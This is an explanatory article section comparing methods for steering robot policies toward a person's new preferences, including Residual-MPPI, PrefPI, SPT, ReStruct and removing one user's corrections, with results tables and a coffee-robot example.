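Residual-MPPI leaves the policy unchanged and adjusts its actions by planning while the robot acts. It takes a sequence of actions from the policy, creates many random variations of it, and uses a dynamics model to predict where each one leads. It scores each variation by summing r_new + ω′ log π over its steps, then combines the variations, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

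GT Sophy tends to cut across the grass beside the track, which would be risky with a real car. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the course.

| | Lap time | Steps off the course | Laps of data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy | 117.8 s | 93 | None |
| Residual-MPPI | 123.3 s | 9 | About 2,000 |
| Residual-MPPI with an updated dynamics model | 122.9 s | 4 | About 2,100 |
| New policy trained with residual Q-learning | 130.0 s | 1 | Over 80,000 |

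Planning made the car 4% to 5% slower but removed at least 90% of the steps off the course. Training a new policy removed almost all of them, but that policy drove too cautiously. It also needed much more data, and could not yet complete a lap after 2,000 laps of training.

The car also failed to complete a lap when the planner used only the new penalty, without log π, since the simplest way to stay on the course is to stand still.

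On four simulated walking, running and swimming robots, Residual-MPPI earned more total reward than a version that knew the original reward. The policy's probabilities reflect consequences beyond the limited number of steps that a planner looks ahead. But in three of the four tests, leaving out log π made almost no difference, because the search still started from the policy's own actions. Including it clearly helped only with a four-legged robot that had to run forwards and received the new reward for moving sideways.

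All of these tests were in simulation, and the method needs an accurate dynamics model. It also needs the probability of each action. This is a problem for diffusion and flow-matching policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise and don't directly provide its probability.

Residual-MPPI and MEReQ show that a robot can follow a new preference without knowing its old reward. But both add an explicit reward and then have to optimise it, so they don't show that a robot can do without a reward altogether.

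### Steering towards behaviour the policy never shows

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, dispense with the explicit reward and try to reach behaviour that the original policy practically never produces. Their method works in rounds:

1. The robot carries out the task several dozen times.
2. The person selects the attempts she likes best.
3. The same network trains in two modes. One imitates the selected attempts, and the other imitates all successful attempts so far.
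4. The program exaggerates the difference between the two modes to create the next policy.

The last step is called classifier-free guidance. In theory, it gives each trajectory the probability

p_new(τ) ∝ p(τ) × (p_selected(τ) / p(τ))ʷ

where w is the strength of the guidance. Suppose that the robot takes route B in 10% of its attempts, but half of the selected attempts use it. With w = 1, the new policy imitates the selection and takes B half of the time. With w = 2, the probability rises to 0.90.

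This formula can't create a route whose probability is zero either. But in practice, the guidance acts on the network's output, which can go beyond the examples. Suppose, as a simplification, that the general mode would lift a cube by 10 centimetres and the selected mode by 11. With w = 5, the value used in the simulations, the guided policy aims for 10 + 5 × (11 − 10) = 15 centimetres. The next round starts from these higher lifts, so the person can select behaviour that did not exist before.

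On a real arm that moved a cube to a plate, the greatest height rose from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres after three rounds of 50 attempts. In separate tests, the robot learned to finish the task in 10.8 seconds instead of 19.8 and to throw the cube about 4.5 times as far. It completed the task more than 90% of the time in most rounds.

Rho and colleagues also compared PrefPI with FDPP, which learns a reward from preferences and then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy. Both methods received the same number of labels, but FDPP used about twice as many robot attempts. PrefPI changed the policy more in two of three simulated tests of new behaviour. In the third, FDPP learned a larger detour and completed the task more often, while PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30%. When the aim was only to succeed more often, FDPP did much worse than PrefPI, possibly because 50 labels per round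 were too few to learn an accurate reward.

These results are evidence that a learned reward is not always better, but they also show that steering a policy without one can make it worse at its task. The outcome depended on how varied the original policy was. Rho and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations with heights between 12.5 and 17.5 centimetres and another on heights between 14 and 16 centimetres. PrefPI raised the first policy's height to about 24 centimetres with a success rate above 85%, and the second's to about 20 centimetres with a success rate of roughly 50%.

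For the coffee robot, PrefPI would probably work if the policy already produced slightly different curves over the desk, because the owner could pick the one farthest from the laptop in each round. If every attempt followed the same straight line, the robot could learn little from her choices.

### Telling the policy what the person prefers

A person could also write her preference into the instruction. *LIBERO-PeRM* tests six vision-language-action policies with no training on preferences. The strongest, π0.5, completed 97.5% of the tasks with a preference about motion, such as avoiding an object, and all of the tasks with a preference about skill, such as picking up a mug by its handle. Its preference scores were only 24.4% and 25%. Each completed attempt can score 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, and these averages match what a policy would get if every completed attempt scored 0.25. The policy did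 the tasks but seems mostly not to have followed the preferences.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations of preferences raised π0.5's overall preference score to 82%, but the score was only 28% in rooms with a new layout. Training first on ordinary tasks and then on preferences reduced success on tasks without a preference to 52%, compared with 91% after training on both together. However, training on both together lowered success on tasks with motion preferences from 90% to 67%.

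The policies had particular trouble separating preferences that they had learned together. π0.5 was trained on preference A alone and on A and B together, then tested on B alone. It completed 37.5% of the tasks but never satisfied B. With a weighted sum, following B alone would only require setting the weight of A to zero. When a preference conflicted with the task, the robot completed the task in 33% of attempts, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in the rest.

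Hong and colleagues' method, SPT, trains a policy to follow preference commands and extends this to new tasks. In the first stage, one network learns from labelled demonstrations both to act on a command such as "grasp low" and to recognise which preference a demonstration shows. In the second stage, the network labels demonstrations of a new task, and the policy trains on these labelled demonstrations. In use, the person chooses a command from the same fixed list.

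The recogniser labelled 96.4% of the new demonstrations correctly across five preferences, including how wide a detour to make round an obstacle. The policy then followed commands 83.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% after fine-tuning without labels. Guessing would give about 50%. Task success was almost the same with and without labels. On a real robot arm, SPT followed the command in 37 of 40 trials, and the ordinary method did so in 21.

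An ablation shows that a policy can easily lose this kind of control. Before any training on the new task, the policy from the first stage followed commands about where to place an object 80% of the time and commands about where to grasp it 88% of the time. Fine-tuning on the new task without labels reduced these figures to 52% and 50%, while SPT kept them at 83% and 90%. The robot fine-tuned without labels learns the task but forgets how to follow preferences, which is the reverse of catastrophic reward forgetting.

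SPT needs a lot of preparation. Each preference had 1,600 labelled demonstrations from eight earlier tasks, and every new task needed another 100. The new demonstrations must already contain both behaviours, and most tests offered only two choices, such as high or low. The owner could ask for a wide detour if that were one of the choices, but she couldn't teach SPT that a cup matters more when it is full.

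### Editing the policy's structure

*Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReStruct, a method that changes a policy by editing a readable part of it. The policy has two levels. The upper level is a state machine, a diagram whose states represent phases of the task, such as reaching and grasping, and whose arrows show which phases can come next. The lower level is a neural controller that turns each phase into precise movements.

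If a person says "pick up the red cube first", a vision-language model translates this into a logical formula. A program then converts the formula into a second state machine that accepts only sequences in which the red cube is picked up first. Combining the two machines leaves only the sequences that both allow, while the controller stays frozen.

A plan can be logically correct but physically impossible. For example, an arm that grasps a can from above may be unable to fit it into a shelf. ReStruct therefore replays stored demonstrations through the new state machine, discards those that break the preference, and uses the rest to suggest actions. Without this replay, the robot completed a cube-stacking task as preferred 14% of the time, compared with 98% with it.

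On average, ReStruct completed the task and satisfied the preference in 70.9% of simulated trials and 92.5% of trials on a real robot. It clearly outperformed π0.5 when π0.5 received the preference in its instruction. But ReStruct can use only behaviours from the demonstrations, alone or in new combinations. It also works only with this kind of two-level policy, and converting another policy into one reduces its performance.

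ReStruct is the clearest example of representing a preference outside the reward. As with a list of features, people can inspect its state machine, and a program can change it without changing the rest of the robot. The state machine suits preferences about order or choice of object better than a trade-off between a longer route and a smaller risk to the laptop, which is more naturally written as a weighted sum.

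### Can a policy forget one person's corrections?

When several people correct the same policy, their preferences mix in its parameters. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot that three users corrected in turn, in four sessions each, and trained the policy after every session. They then tried to remove one user's influence, aiming for the policy that training without her would have produced. Because the users were programs, they could compute this target by rerunning the whole simulation without her.

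Whether the robot could forget a user depended on how the users gave their corrections. If they took over control completely, it could forget one of them, but only by returning to the policy saved before that user's first session and repeating everyone else's training in the original order. The result was as close to the target as the randomness of training allowed. Deleting the user's data and retraining on the rest all at once worked less well, mainly because the order was lost.

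When users only nudged the robot, no method reached the target except with the strongest and weakest nudges. The nudged action is a mix of the robot's action and the one the user wants. If she moves the action 30% of the way towards her choice, the other 70% comes from the robot and reflects what earlier users taught it. Earlier users therefore still influence her data after their own data are gone.

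Continuing to train without the removed user weakened her habits but did not always erase them. When all the remaining users opposed a habit, it shrank to 15% of its original strength and stayed there, because the robot kept reusing her old corrections in training. Deleting those corrections reduced the habit to 2%.

These were simple simulated tasks with scripted users, and the study didn't compare policies with editable rewards. An editable reward would not solve the whole problem. Suppose two flatmates both worry about their laptops. The first pushes the coffee robot away, which changes the weight on exposure from 0 to −0.7, so the second never has a reason to push. If the first moves out and the robot subtracts her update, the weight returns to 0 and the robot carries coffee over the second flatmate's laptop, even though she would have taught it not to if the first had never lived there.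 But with a named feature, the second flatmate can at least see that the weight is 0 and change it.

### When is an editable reward worth the trouble?

The approaches differ in what it takes to add a preference, whether a person can read it, and how she can withdraw it.

| Approach | Cost of a new preference | Can a person read it? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named features and a planner | A little human input and a new search | Yes | Change the weight and plan again |
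| Reward network and a trained policy | Comparisons and reinforcement learning | Hardly | Restore saved copies of the reward and the policy |
| Residual-MPPI | An added reward, once there is a dynamics model | Yes, if the added reward is simple | Remove the added reward |
| PrefPI | Several rounds of robot attempts and training | No | Restore a saved copy of the policy |
| SPT | A new command, if it is on the list | The command, but not how the policy carries it out | Give another command |
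| ReStruct | A sentence, if the behaviours are in the demonstrations | Yes | Restore the original state machine |

Robots may need retraining whether or not they use a reward. A robot with a reward network and a trained policy needs it, whereas SPT changes behaviour as soon as the person gives a different command. The strong case for an editable reward therefore depends on combining named features with a planner. This combination is easy to change and can produce a route that nobody has demonstrated.

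It also requires someone to provide the features, the positions of objects and a planner that can handle the task, a requirement the table leaves out. That is realistic for an arm carrying a cup past a laptop, but much harder for a robot that folds laundry using camera images. Policies that imitate demonstrations are attractive for such tasks because nobody has to write a reward.

The two kinds of system could also work together. An imitation policy could handle the general movement, while a person teaches the laptop feature with a few traces and a planner adds it as a new reward, as in Residual-MPPI. MEReQ is similar, but it used features the researchers chose in advance, and Wang and colleagues wrote their added rewards by hand. If the policy almost never goes round the laptop, someone would first have to give it more varied demonstrations or widen its behaviour with a few rounds of PrefPI.
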